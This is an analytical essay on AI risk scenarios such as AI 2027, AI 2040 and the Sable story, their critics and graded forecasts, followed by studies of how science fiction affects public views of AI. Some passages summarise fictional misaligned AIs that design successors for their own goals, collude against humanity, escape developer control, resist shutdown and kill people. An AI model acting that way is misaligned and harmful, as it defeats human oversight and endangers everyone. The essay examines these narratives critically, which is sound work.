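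In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues its AI development, and Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's goals. Robots build factories that build more robots. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a peace deal that suits them, and in 2030 they use a biological weapon to kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI, which happens to work, though nobody can be sure of it at the time.

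Unlike Skynet, the AIs in *AI 2027* never fight an evenly matched war, so the story avoids the feature of *The Terminator* that skluug attributed to the needs of the plot. But it has other weak points. The AIs are far more capable than people by the end of 2027 but wait until 2030 to act. Lifland suggests that they want enough robots and power stations to survive alone, but admits the team didn't think much about the exact timing. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would take so little of its resources.

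### Gaps that the writing exposed

Kokotajlo's favourite discovery was lie detectors, which nobody on the team had been thinking about. In one war game, the players had their AIs design a machine that could tell whether a person was lying. The United States and China could then enforce a treaty by asking each other's leaders every day whether anyone was cheating. The president also used the machine to test officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

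He had learned from an earlier, unpublished scenario that once one of the companies is clearly ahead, its rivals gain from demanding regulation, because rules would hold the leader back. A reader can assess that claim without believing any of the story. The lie detectors are more doubtful, since the team judged only that such a machine was "probably possible". Both ideas are examples of what Wei Dai called fictional insight, a hypothesis that somebody still has to test.

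The team learned most from failing to write an ending in which the world slows down for long enough to solve alignment properly, in case a few months wasn't sufficient. They couldn't come up with international politics they believed for it, so they settled for a hopeful ending that depends on luck. People who call for a long pause in general terms never run into this difficulty. But being unable to imagine a path is weak evidence that none exists, and the same team published a story with a ten-year delay the following year.

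These benefits go mainly to the writers. A reader sees only the finished answers and can't tell which ones the team struggled over. Kokotajlo therefore wants other people to write their own scenarios, even if they spend only two or three hours on them. Two people who have each written one can compare them and find the month in which they diverge. He would particularly like optimists at AI companies to try, because he thinks their essays about a wonderful future skip over how somebody makes the AI safe.

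### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project used this experience to develop a test for other people's proposals. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer should ask what happens next and whether every government and company has already done whatever best serves its interests. The team gives several examples of proposals that might fail.

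One example is a proposal to retrain workers, which rests on an analogy with earlier waves of automation, when displaced workers moved into new jobs. But if an AI can do all office work, anyone writing the story has to explain where those people go, whether there are enough manual jobs for them, and how soon the AI learns to run robots that do those jobs too. The analogy may still hold, but someone who only mentions the Industrial Revolution doesn't have to answer these questions. Here fiction is used to test a non-fictional analogy, which is the reverse of the usual complaint.

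Another example is legal liability for AI companies. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must choose between deploying a system it doesn't trust and losing its lead to China. The team can't see how the prospect of a lawsuit would change that choice. A supporter of liability could reply that it addresses other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI, and the team accepts this. But the example also shows how an author can bias the test, because liability looks useless in a story whose author has already decided that the main problem is a race to superintelligence. A fair test would use several stories, some by people who disagree.

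A policy can pass the test and still be bad. The team compares the story to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid, which lets the client reject unrealistic plans but doesn't settle who should get the contract. The team also lists drawbacks of its method. Writers can become more confident just because they have imagined something in detail, and they can prepare for one future at the expense of others. A scenario also can't easily show how strongly its writers believe each part, because a sentence like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" would be awkward. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can.) In 2007, Yudkowsky made the same point about novelists.

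### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its next large scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026, introducing it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. While writing it, the team noticed that the two countries were signing an agreement before anyone had built the technology to verify it. This changed what the team thought governments should do first, and they added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story.

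*Plan A* doesn't fit neatly on either side of Kokotajlo's line between forecasts and fiction. The team wrote it to argue for a policy, and he considers writing to prove a point a mark of fiction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander calls it a wish list. Hamamoto, in a column for the Japanese company TIMEWELL, reports that the team gives its plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening and an all-out race 25% to 50%. Recommending an unlikely course isn't dishonest as long as readers know which kind of story they are reading, and the label helps with this more than anything in the prose could.

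Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* attacks the agreement at the centre of the story. Both countries may fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who should be ahead. The plan attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that kept America ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Verification can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but it doesn't give the country a reason to make them. This is a serious objection of the kind that scenario scrutiny should produce, since Friedman can name the step that fails because the team wrote the steps down.

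### The stories in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky himself now writes stories about AI. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens its chapters with parables. In one, birdlike aliens who evolved to care deeply about having the correct number of stones in a nest (a prime number) argue over whether other intelligent creatures would care about it too. The parable illustrates the claim that a value can seem obvious to everyone who holds it and still be an accident of how they came to exist. Readers may agree that an AI with a different origin might not share human values, but the parable doesn't show how different the AI's values would be, or whether training on human writing would bring them closer to human ones.

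The middle of the book is a longer story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its developer's control, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer it as a forecast of particular events, unlike *AI 2027*, whose writers wanted people to grade the details. They argue that some endings are easier to predict than the path to them, as anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. Showing that one of Sable's tricks wouldn't work therefore doesn't weaken their main claim, but the story doesn't support that claim either. The claim depends on whether the ending really is as predictable as melting ice, and Thorstad's doubts about how much instrumental convergence predicts apply fully to that question.

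Some readers charge that Yudkowsky's later dialogues commit the fallacy he named. In one from October 2025, two machines called Klurl and Trapaucius, after two inventors in Stanisław Lem's stories, watch primitive humans and argue about whether such creatures could ever be trusted or dangerous. The charge is partly right because Yudkowsky writes both sides, so the complacent machine's defeat shows only that he thinks complacency is wrong. A reader could correct for that by giving the complacent machine LeCun's best replies to Russell and seeing whether it still loses.

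But the dialogue also relies on facts. Humans became powerful, and they want things that natural selection never favoured, such as contraception. Those facts would support the argument equally well in an essay. They are a single case, though, chosen by someone who already knew how it turned out, and the dispute is about whether machines resemble it.

### Marcus: vividness in place of argument

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the most thorough critic of *AI 2027*, read part of it in draft, and the team thanks him among its reviewers. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he mostly praises the aim of stirring people to act and finds the text fun to read. But he calls it "a work of fiction, not a work of science", and argues that it relies on narrative technique where it should rely on forecasting.

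Marcus's best evidence is a close reading of how the story gets from one AI to the next. Agent-1 resembles products that companies were already demonstrating. Agent-2 improves because data centres full of its copies "work day and night" producing artificial training data. Marcus points out that this works for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. Nobody knows how to check invented data about a drone war between India and Pakistan, or the effects of a 30% tariff. At Agent-3, the story moves to politics, and the president's advisers see the system in a briefing. Their reaction makes Agent-3 seem real without explaining how anyone built it. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped Marcus spot such techniques.

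Marcus overstates his case when he writes that the team offers no serious analysis of alternatives. The team wrote two endings, as he acknowledges in a footnote, and published numerical forecasts alongside them. He calls the appendix on timelines thoughtful, but points out that it supports only the claim that superhuman coding *could* arrive by 2027, and that only one of its three forecasts gives that even a 50% chance. Superhuman coding is also just one of the things the plot requires. A reader who finishes the story and skips the appendix will be much more convinced than the team's own numbers justify.

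Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang object to the form itself. Jasmine Sun, the interviewer at jasmi.news, summarises their argument: AI 2027 obscures how much people can still change and relies on its authors' credentials to make doom look inevitable. Sun also doubts many of the predictions, but she likes the format, partly because dated predictions can be publicly proved wrong.

### Eight steps at 5% each

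Marcus supposes that the whole story needs eight developments and gives each a 1 in 20 chance, which he considers generous. If they are independent, the chance of all eight is 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion. He concludes that the chance that the story's "race" ending happens within a decade is "indistinguishable from zero", and that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer comes almost entirely from the 5%:

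| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight, if they are independent |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

If each of the eight steps has an 80% chance, the whole story has about one chance in six, which is enough to worry about. Marcus doesn't list the steps or defend a figure for each, so his calculation reflects his scepticism without adding a reason for it.

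Marcus assumes for simplicity that the steps are independent, but several of them have a common cause. If AI begins to speed up AI research, then better memory, better training methods and better robots all become more likely. Suppose there is a 5% chance of such a speed-up, and each of the eight steps has a 90% chance if it happens and a 0.5% chance if it doesn't. Each step still has about a 5% chance overall, as Marcus supposed, but the chance of all eight is now 0.05 × 0.9^8, or about 2%. That is some 550 million times his figure.

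Timing is another problem. Marcus correctly writes that if any step is late, the entire timeline moves back, but his multiplication counts a story that comes true in 2032 as if it never came true.

Finally, the exact story can be very improbable even when its general outcome isn't. Kokotajlo agrees that the chance of "literally this scenario" is extremely small. Lifland recalls that the team gave only a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals it assigned to its AIs. But an AI might also resist control with other goals, or without inventing the story's private machine language. If there were a thousand mutually exclusive routes to a takeover, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance of a takeover would be 10%, yet a detailed story about any one route would almost certainly not come true. Nobody knows how many routes there are, so Marcus's calculation can't show that the danger is negligible.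 He also mentions Linda the bank teller, the standard example of the conjunction fallacy. That is a fair warning to readers who judge the danger by how convincing they found the plot, because a well-told story about one route can't show that the danger is large.

### "Disguised fan fiction"

The linguist Emily Bender, who co-hosts a podcast that mocks exaggerated claims about AI, had been calling *AI 2027* bad fan fiction. Bender (2025) explains and revises that label in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*. Fan fiction borrows characters and settings from other people's stories, and she thinks it can be excellent. Its readers already know the world, so the writer can leave a lot unexplained. She found that *AI 2027* likewise made sense only to readers familiar with a world that Bostrom and like-minded writers had laid out. Since she isn't a fan of that world, she decided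 she couldn't judge whether *AI 2027* was good fan fiction. She objected instead to how it was presented, and thought "dishonest or disguised fan fiction" was a better name.

The charge that *AI 2027* is dishonest is hard to sustain, since its second sentence reads, "We wrote a scenario", and the page describes it as one of many possible futures. Bender's point about shared assumptions is stronger. The story takes for granted that an AI good at programming would soon become good at AI research, and then at everything. People who have discussed this idea for twenty years may no longer notice that it needs an argument. Marcus also found that the text didn't defend a central premise, that superhuman AI would matter more than the Industrial Revolution.

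This also affects how much reassurance readers can take from the hundred or more people who commented on the draft. The acknowledged reviewers include sceptics such as Marcus, but many work on AI risk, and a reviewer who shares a premise is unlikely to ask for evidence of it. Even so, an assumption that comes from a small circle of enthusiasts can be true. Bender shows where the story needs support, but to show that it is false she would have to argue about AI research itself.

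In replies to readers on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo wrote that critics had been making the charge of science fiction for decades and were finding it harder to make with a straight face, because the largest technology companies now openly plan to build superintelligence and some of the most-cited AI scientists warn that it could kill everyone. This is a reasonable answer to people who dismiss the whole subject, but it doesn't answer Bender, who thinks the companies believe the same story.

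### Readers, and what they did with it

In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) write that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including JD Vance, the US vice president. Marcus wrote that Vance claimed to have read it. In the scenario, Vance wins the 2028 election, though the team had little confidence in that guess. Congressional staff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have played the team's war game. Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 and published a recording and extract of his testimony in Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*.

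Lifland said AI 2027 got more attention than he had expected, and he was pleased that some critics thought the scenario was wrong but worth reading. The follow-up work disappointed him. The project had offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, and about 15 people entered, but most of the entries were poor. In one, superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a data centre after years in which little had happened. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved to global governance. If the value of scenarios lies in having many to compare, the project has so far prompted few useful alternatives to its own very famous one.

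The scenario may also have helped the wrong people. Marcus argues that tales of imminent superintelligence are free marketing for the companies racing to build it, and that a plot about Chinese spies encourages hawks in both the United States and China. He would prefer an international research effort modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory. Kokotajlo says this worry keeps him up at night. He expects companies to quote *AI 2027* to investors and to cite China as a reason for cutting corners, but thinks they would find another excuse without it. He says keeping quiet would be like refusing to mention the cliff ahead in case the bus driver accelerates. Neither man has data on whether the story slowed anyone down or sped them up.

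### How the dated claims have fared

The claims in AI 2027 have dates, so people can compare them with events. The AI Futures Project did this itself in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and again in an update on 16 August.

| In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025: agents impress in demonstrations and bungle real tasks | Broadly right |
| Mid-2025: the best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 74.5% |
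| June 2025: leading AI companies are worth $500 billion | OpenAI reached this in October |
| Late 2025: the leading company's annual revenue runs at $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Late 2025: OpenBrain is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The top US companies were at most about 2 months apart |
| Early 2026: AI begins to automate coding | Right, in the team's view |
| Mid-2026: China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority | No sign of it |
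| Mid-2026: the best Chinese models are about 6 months behind | About 7 months |

In February the team estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though another way of averaging the same predictions gave 75% or more. In August it estimated 70% to 90%. The team is grading its own predictions, and some are vague enough to be graded generously. But it has also published its misses, including an error in a graph of the length of tasks AIs can handle. Outside critics, including the blogger titotal, had found faults in its timelines model, and the team corrected some of them.

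Marcus's doubts have a mixed record. He seriously doubted that an AI would be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, and he was right. By the team's own account, AIs were then helping a lot with coding but much less with the rest of the work. He also wrongly expected such systems to remain "just a demo, still being debugged" for years. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025. A year later Kokotajlo told the senators that AIs write almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. Marcus thought the scenario almost certainly underestimated the time available by years, if not decades. So far the delay has been a matter of months, though small early delays could grow.

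The team's forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and by early 2026 he had pushed it back to 2030. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The August update shortened the team's timelines slightly again. In September Kokotajlo told the Senate that he saw about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028.

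Other informed people still disagree with Kokotajlo. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a November conversation between him and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that AIs will surpass every human expert before 2029 through a burst of self-improvement. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. Both think either figure is high enough to require a serious plan.

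A good record on the early chapters gives only limited support to the later ones. The claims that have come true are mostly about products, money and programming, and someone could have extrapolated many of them from existing trends. The takeover depends on further claims about what goals highly capable AIs would have and whether people could correct them. The team described April 2027, still four months away, as the last point at which its scenario felt close to a robust prediction.

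## Whether science fiction changes what the public thinks of AI

In most experiments, briefly reminding people of a film did little to change their opinions of AI. These experiments tested parts of the assumption that such films have a large effect, which people who avoid film comparisons and people who welcome them both tend to make. Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, and many more have seen *The Terminator*, but those numbers don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

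### Killer robots

Some of the earliest tests concerned weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a human decision. Its critics suspected that much of its persuasive power came from its name. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, recalls that a *Forbes* writer accused the campaign of "scare-mongering" with Hollywood archetypes. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in a passage quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), wondered whether people would fear such machines at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films.

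Carpenter interviewed the campaign's leaders and observed its events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). In Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor*, she reports that they were reacting to real military robots, which they saw taking people out of decisions about targets. The network of scientists and philosophers that raised the alarm in 2009 doesn't mention science fiction in its mission statement. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter writes that most of the film references came from journalists and independent bloggers. She also noticed that experts and officials who disagreed sharply used silly science fiction metaphors to ease tension and share a laugh, an effect that a survey of the public would miss.

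In an early survey, Carpenter found the same support for a ban whether the question named the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or described a campaign against fully autonomous weapons. She and Kevin Young then surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans in an experiment published in 2018, which they describe in Good Authority. They asked everyone which films and series they had seen from a list of hits that included several about killer robots. Half the sample answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so they already had films in mind, and the other half answered it afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

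Neither the film questions nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But with about 500 people in each half, the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a shift of five percentage points. The result is evidence against a large effect of the reminder, but a small effect remains possible.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more so when the questions about films came first. Heavy viewers chose to watch these films, so their opposition might have other causes. But the experiment varied the order of the questions, which suggests that being reminded of the films increased fans' opposition. Fans were a small part of the sample, however, so this result could more easily be due to chance.

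When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. People don't always know what has influenced them, but someone could hold these objections without ever having seen a film. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), a reply to Carpenter, the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. So opinion can change, at least when people hear something relevant to the decision.

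### Pictures of Skynet

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested pictures instead of labels. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. Some people also read a sentence in favour of AI, some a warning, and some both. People also saw one of three sets of pictures, or none. The first set showed an Amazon speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, the second showed two harmless-looking household robots, and the third showed two film villains: a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the murderous AI from an *Avengers* film. Everyone then said how far they supported developing AI, funding it and banning it, and Bingaman and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

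| What people read besides the definition | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.50 |
| AI can make people safer and solve many problems | 2.59 |
| AI brings many dangers and could end humanity | 2.41 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |

People who read the favourable sentence and people who read the warning scored only 0.18 points apart, and neither group differed reliably from people who read only the definition. The pictures had no significant effect on their own, but they did matter in combination with the sentences. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the warning next to Skynet and Ultron, and highest, at 2.70, among people who read the favourable sentence next to Amazon's and Apple's assistants.

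That half-point gap overstates the effect of the pictures. The two groups also read different sentences. And with sixteen combinations of about 120 people each, chance alone would typically have put about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest averages. The interaction between pictures and sentences explained only about 1% of the variation in people's views.

Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known what to conclude from a picture of a film robot until they read a sentence with the same message. Listeners may likewise not know what to conclude when a speaker uses *The Terminator* only as a label.

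### A full-length film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed each of 56 students one of two whole films. Twenty-nine watched *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which is about journalists and the inventor of a time machine and does not involve robots. Afterwards the students rated how clear an idea they had of what humanlike robots could do for elderly people, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and how willing they would be to use one.

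Students who had seen the robot film rated their idea of such robots one point clearer on a five-point scale. About 16 days later, the difference was still 0.97 points. But they were only 0.16 points more willing to use a robot right after the film and 0.12 points more willing at the follow-up. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Because there were so few students, the true effect on willingness might have been anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds of a point.

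Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect route to acceptance. Students with a clearer idea of the robots felt that the robots fitted their principles better, and those students were more willing to use one. The statistics support this route, but the researchers randomised only the film. A student who already liked the idea of robot carers would have rated both fit and willingness highly after either film. If the film did increase willingness by this route but not overall, something else must have reduced it. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a new technology can also put people off.

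The lasting gain in clarity is the more encouraging result for a speaker who wants to explain AI risk. A film can apparently give people a definite idea of a machine, and they keep that idea for weeks whether or not they come to like the machine. But the students rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they had learned anything true about robots.

Psychologists often explain the influence of stories by narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. An absorbed viewer pictures the events vividly, feels for the characters and argues less with what the story implies. Studies have found little sign that absorption depends on whether people think a story is fact or fiction. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a film can affect people who don't believe it. Transportation might also explain the weak results with labels and logos, because a passing mention of Skynet gives people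 no story to become absorbed in.

Absorption doesn't guarantee an effect either. Appel's students were equally absorbed in the two films, at about 5.2 on a seven-point scale, and the robot film's effect wasn't noticeably different for the most absorbed viewers. An outlandish setting may also make people more careful. Appel and colleagues cite experiments by Rapp and others in which readers used information from a fantastic story to answer questions about the real world, but relied on it less than on information from a story with an everyday setting.

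### Films as prototypes

Surveys have often found that people who watch a lot of science fiction are more favourable than others to new technologies, including therapeutic cloning, gene editing and robotic space probes. If frightening films turned people against technology, we would expect these viewers to be the least favourable.

A February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults measured support for mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and terraforming (making other planets habitable), neither of which is possible yet. It recorded how often people watched science fiction on a four-level scale, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. After adjustment for age, income, politics and other characteristics, each higher level of viewing was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for terraforming, on a five-point scale.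 The gap between the least and most frequent viewers was therefore about 0.9 points for mind uploading and 0.5 for terraforming. People who said they became immersed in science fiction were also more likely to expect both technologies to be developed.

Film and television rarely make mind uploading look appealing. The television series *Black Mirror* has one episode in which dead lovers reunite in a simulated world, but in others people imprison uploaded minds as servants or electrocute them repeatedly.

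Such stories might still attract support because, according to David Kirby, who studies science in the cinema, a film can act as a prototype. It shows a technology working and fulfilling a need before anyone has built it, so viewers can imagine having it even if the plot is a warning. *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film about virtual reality, made people enthusiastic about the technology. Kirby also credits *Minority Report* (2002) with helping the development of gesture-controlled computers.

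If he is right, films could help people accept that machines will become highly capable, but also help them resist the claim that such machines would be dangerous. Somebody who has watched HAL run a spaceship may find it easier to believe that a machine could do so, and may also want one. When a speaker cites HAL as a warning, the audience may remember its conversation more than its murders.

Surveys like these can't show that films cause the enthusiasm. Few people feel strongly enough about terraforming for it to affect what they watch, but many like technology in general, which could lead them both to science fiction and to support for terraforming. Adjusting for age and income doesn't rule this out. Correlations with immersion have the same problem, since people who already find a subject exciting are more easily absorbed in stories about it.

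The simple link does not hold for AI itself. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 1,205 of the people from the picture experiment again about six months later. How much science fiction they watched predicted neither their support for AI in March 2020 nor how that support had changed by the autumn. People who followed technology news did become more supportive, and at the time that news was more often positive than alarming. Later papers have nonetheless cited the study as finding that science fiction viewers are more favourable to AI.

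Science fiction viewing was linked to support only in combination with other habits, and the direction of the link depended on the habit. Among people who followed technology news closely, frequent viewers had a predicted support of 2.89 on the five-point scale, compared with 2.30 for people who didn't watch science fiction. But frequent viewers who regularly talked about technology scored 1.77, while those who never talked about it scored 2.65. Brewer and colleagues suggest that positive news may make fictional villains seem far-fetched, and that people may talk more about menacing machines than helpful ones. Both explanations are guesses. All the interactions together explained less than 1% of the variation in support.

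The same survey asked what first came to mind when people thought about AI. Of the 1,936 people in the first round, 554 (29%) said something about robots, 11% mentioned science fiction, and only 35 (1.8%) named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Some of those who answered "robots" may have been picturing the Terminator, and the question was about AI in general, not AI that kills people. Even so, researchers who expect every listener to think of the film may have overestimated how many do. People who mentioned fiction were no more or less supportive of AI than everyone else.

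### Warnings without the films

Other experiments have left out fiction and tested warnings of extinction directly. The usual complaint about these warnings is that they are so effective that they draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* agreed and blamed Hollywood for much of the problem. In 2023 the editors of *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

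In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with their opening lines about AI's existential risks, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

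The existential headlines did raise concern about existential risk. Their readers rated AI as more capable of causing such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such drop. People thought AI was more likely to cause bias, misinformation and job losses than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

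This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry. It is weaker evidence about public debate, because a person can rate two dangers highly on a questionnaire, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

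People can become more concerned about AI without being ready to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

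Trippenbach and colleagues come from campaign and policy organisations, and they use the result to argue for campaigning on jobs and children. Their method produces a ranking, so some theme had to come last even if all 18 messages were persuasive. Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme, and the mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, a story about someone whose AI therapist left them unsure what was real. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a representative.

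Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk ranked low because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to things that affect their own lives. The research on avoiding thoughts of death has been hard to replicate, but the last explanation fits the ranking well. They also blame film spectacle for making an AI takeover sound like a matter for superheroes, but their survey didn't test this. Extinction came last in a comparison of plain messages, so removing *The Terminator* from a warning about it probably wouldn't be enough to make the warning popular.

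Longer texts can shift some opinions within an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 97 people read a "doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and passed a comprehension test. One of the articles compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. The data were about 37 times as likely if confidence in testing had changed as if it hadn't, and the evidence that views of AI's social effect had changed was far stronger.

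The packet left readers' overall expectations about AI replacing human workers roughly unchanged. The results were inconclusive on whether it changed their expectations about people losing control of AI, the danger closest to the one in *The Terminator*. The analysis compared readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, so it can't rule out that some of them answered as they thought the researchers wanted.

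The study's main experiment, with 718 other readers, compared ordinary descriptions of AI with versions that made it sound human, for example by saying models "think". The wording had little or no effect. Like the "killer robots" label, it changed how the subject sounded without giving people a reason to think differently about it.

### Stories about the reader's own life

While a film shows what might happen to somebody else, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues had people write about a possible future with themselves as the main character (*The As-If Machine*, 2026). An AI system asked about each participant's circumstances, wrote an opening in which something had gone wrong, and suggested phrases as the participant continued the story for six or seven minutes. Other participants read an expert's story or used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

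One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and participants imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist. Another, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. The figures below show, in standard deviations, how much more the personal stories affected people than each alternative did. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| | Compared with reading the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
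|---|---|---|
| Science funding: the issue feels close | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack: the issue feels close | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite attack: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The personal stories reliably made a problem feel closer, but this changed people's views on satellite policy much more than their views on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think many people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years. If that is the reason, a story about AI may change people's views less in late 2026, when AI is constantly in the news, than it would have in 2020.

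The comparison between the personal story and the expert's story is also harder to interpret for science funding. The expert's story was about a girl cured by a new cancer treatment, so the two stories differed in subject as well as in whose life they described. For satellites, both groups imagined an attack that disrupted everyday life, and the personal story still had a medium-sized effect on policy views.

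Many of the participants who said what had gone wrong complained about details they couldn't believe. The 14-month wait made the problem feel real to some people, but others found it ridiculous. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common criticism, with 29 of 78 substantive complaints, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Other participants became so involved in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy. A scenario about AI could have both problems. A precise account of how a machine takes over helps readers picture it, but it also gives them more details to reject, and they may remember the hero's escape better than why the machine resisted shutdown.

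Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't study AI risk, and their participants wrote stories instead of watching them. The changes in attitude also depended more on whether the issue felt relevant to participants' own lives than on how absorbed they became. If the same is true of films, *The Terminator* might have little effect on attitudes despite being absorbing, because its soldiers and cyborgs are remote from most viewers' lives. A story about an AI agent that locks a family out of its bank account might have more effect, though nobody has compared the two.

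### Effects that one session can't measure

Nearly all these experiments measured opinions once, within minutes of the headline, picture or story. Appel and colleagues were an exception, following up after 16 days. Brewer and colleagues waited six months, but they were studying people's existing viewing habits. Most persuasion fades, so an immediate measurement may exaggerate the effect. It could also understate the effect of fiction. In 2007 Appel and Tobias Richter reported that fictional stories can become more persuasive over time, perhaps because people remember a claim longer than its source.

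A more basic problem with testing films this famous is that the people in the control groups grew up with rebellious machines too. When a picture of Skynet has no effect, that shows that one more reminder adds little to what people already have in mind, not that forty years of films had no effect. Scharre was asking about a world in which Cameron never made the films, and an experiment can't erase them from people's memories. Surveys before and after a new film's release come closer to an answer, and researchers have run them for several disaster films.

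None of these experiments put a film reference inside a technical argument. Bingaman and colleagues came closest, but their warning was a single sentence saying that AI could end humanity, with no explanation of how. To find out whether HAL helps people understand instrumental convergence, researchers would have to give all participants the same explanation of why a machine might resist shutdown, mention HAL to only half of them, and test what they learned.

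A better test than asking people whether they understood would be to describe a new machine with a dull goal, such as Wiener's bottle factory, and ask whether it would have any reason to avoid being switched off. People who had followed the argument should say yes and be able to explain why. Those who only remembered the film might say no, unless the machine became conscious or began to hate its owners.

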